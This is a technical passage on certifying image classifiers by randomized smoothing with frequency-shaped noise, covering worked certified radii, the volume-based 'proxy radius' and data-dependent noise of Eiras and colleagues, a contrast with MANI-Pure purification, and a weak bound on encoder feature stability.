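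If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in each low-frequency coefficient and 0.1 in each of the others, a top probability of 0.99 gives a certificate that covers low-frequency perturbations up to an ℓ2 size of 1.16 and high-frequency ones up to 0.23. When a perturbation has both parts, a larger low-frequency part lowers the limit on the high-frequency part. For example, if the low-frequency part has size 0.8, the high-frequency part can have size 0.17 at most.

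If the low band is the lowest 28 × 28 coefficients in each channel of a 224-pixel image, the noise has a root-mean-square size of about 30/255. Certifying a radius of 1.16 with equal noise in every direction would require a standard deviation of 0.5 everywhere, or about 128/255. That much noise would obscure most photographs and make it much harder to keep the top probability at 0.99.

The certified sizes are still small. An ℓ2 size of 1.16 spread evenly over the image is a uniform shift of about 0.8/255, less than one step of an 8-bit image. But a budget with fewer waves can allow much larger certified sizes. Certifying a uniform shift of 8/255 in all three channels at the same probability requires noise of 5.2 on each channel's coefficient for uniform brightness, which changes that channel's brightness by only about 6/255 per draw.

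Testers estimate these probabilities from samples. To establish with 99.9% confidence that the top probability is at least 0.99, a tester needs at least 688 noisy copies, and the classifier has to give the same answer for all of them.

Eiras and colleagues choose the noise for each image to maximize the volume of the certified region, while ensuring that the region still contains the best ℓ2 ball. On CIFAR-10, this gave one set of networks a certified accuracy of 77% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, compared with 62% when each image had its own noise level but the same noise in all directions, and 51% with a single fixed level. The corresponding ImageNet figures were 70%, 59% and 56%.

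Volume is a poor guide for smooth budgets, however. Eiras and colleagues report it as a "proxy radius", the geometric mean of the limits over all directions. In the two-level example, 63 of every 64 coefficients belong to the high band, so the proxy radius is 0.24, barely above the high-frequency limit, although the low-frequency limit is five times as large. For a test of smooth changes, it is better to fix s(k) first, make σ(k) proportional to it, and report how many images the certificate covers.

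Fixing the noise in advance also avoids a logical problem. If the noise depends on the image, an attacked image may get different noise from the original, so the proof for the original no longer covers it. Eiras and colleagues handle this by storing the regions they have already certified and checking new images against them. In their reported results, the classifier abstains when two regions overlap. This adds modestly to certification time, which rises from 110 to 147 seconds per ImageNet image, but memory use grows as more regions are stored, and the outcome can depend on the order of the images. Limits based on each image's spectrum, as in IFAP, would raise the same problem with the proof, but limits from a fixed table of visibility thresholds or lighting measurements would not.

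Removing adversarial perturbations and certifying robustness to smooth changes also call for different noise spectra. *MANI-Pure*, which adds noise to remove adversarial perturbations, argues that strong noise at low frequencies destroys the image's content while weak noise at high frequencies leaves attacks intact, so it aims noise at the frequencies that attacks favour. But a certificate for smooth changes needs strong noise at low frequencies, where photographs have most of their content.

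All of this concerns the answer of the smoothed classifier, not the answer or the features of the original model. Averaging an encoder's features over the same noise gives some guarantee, but a weak one. If the features have length 1, the difference between two averages is at most

$$2\,\big(2\Phi(r/2)-1\big)$$

where r is the weighted distance √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) and Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative probability. At r = 2.33, the edge of the certified region for answers, the bound is 1.51 out of a possible 2, which says almost nothing. To guarantee a movement of at most 0.08, r has to be about 0.1, or a low-frequency perturbation of ℓ2 size 0.05 in the example. The bound uses only the features' length, so an encoder whose features vary little under the noise could have a much better one.
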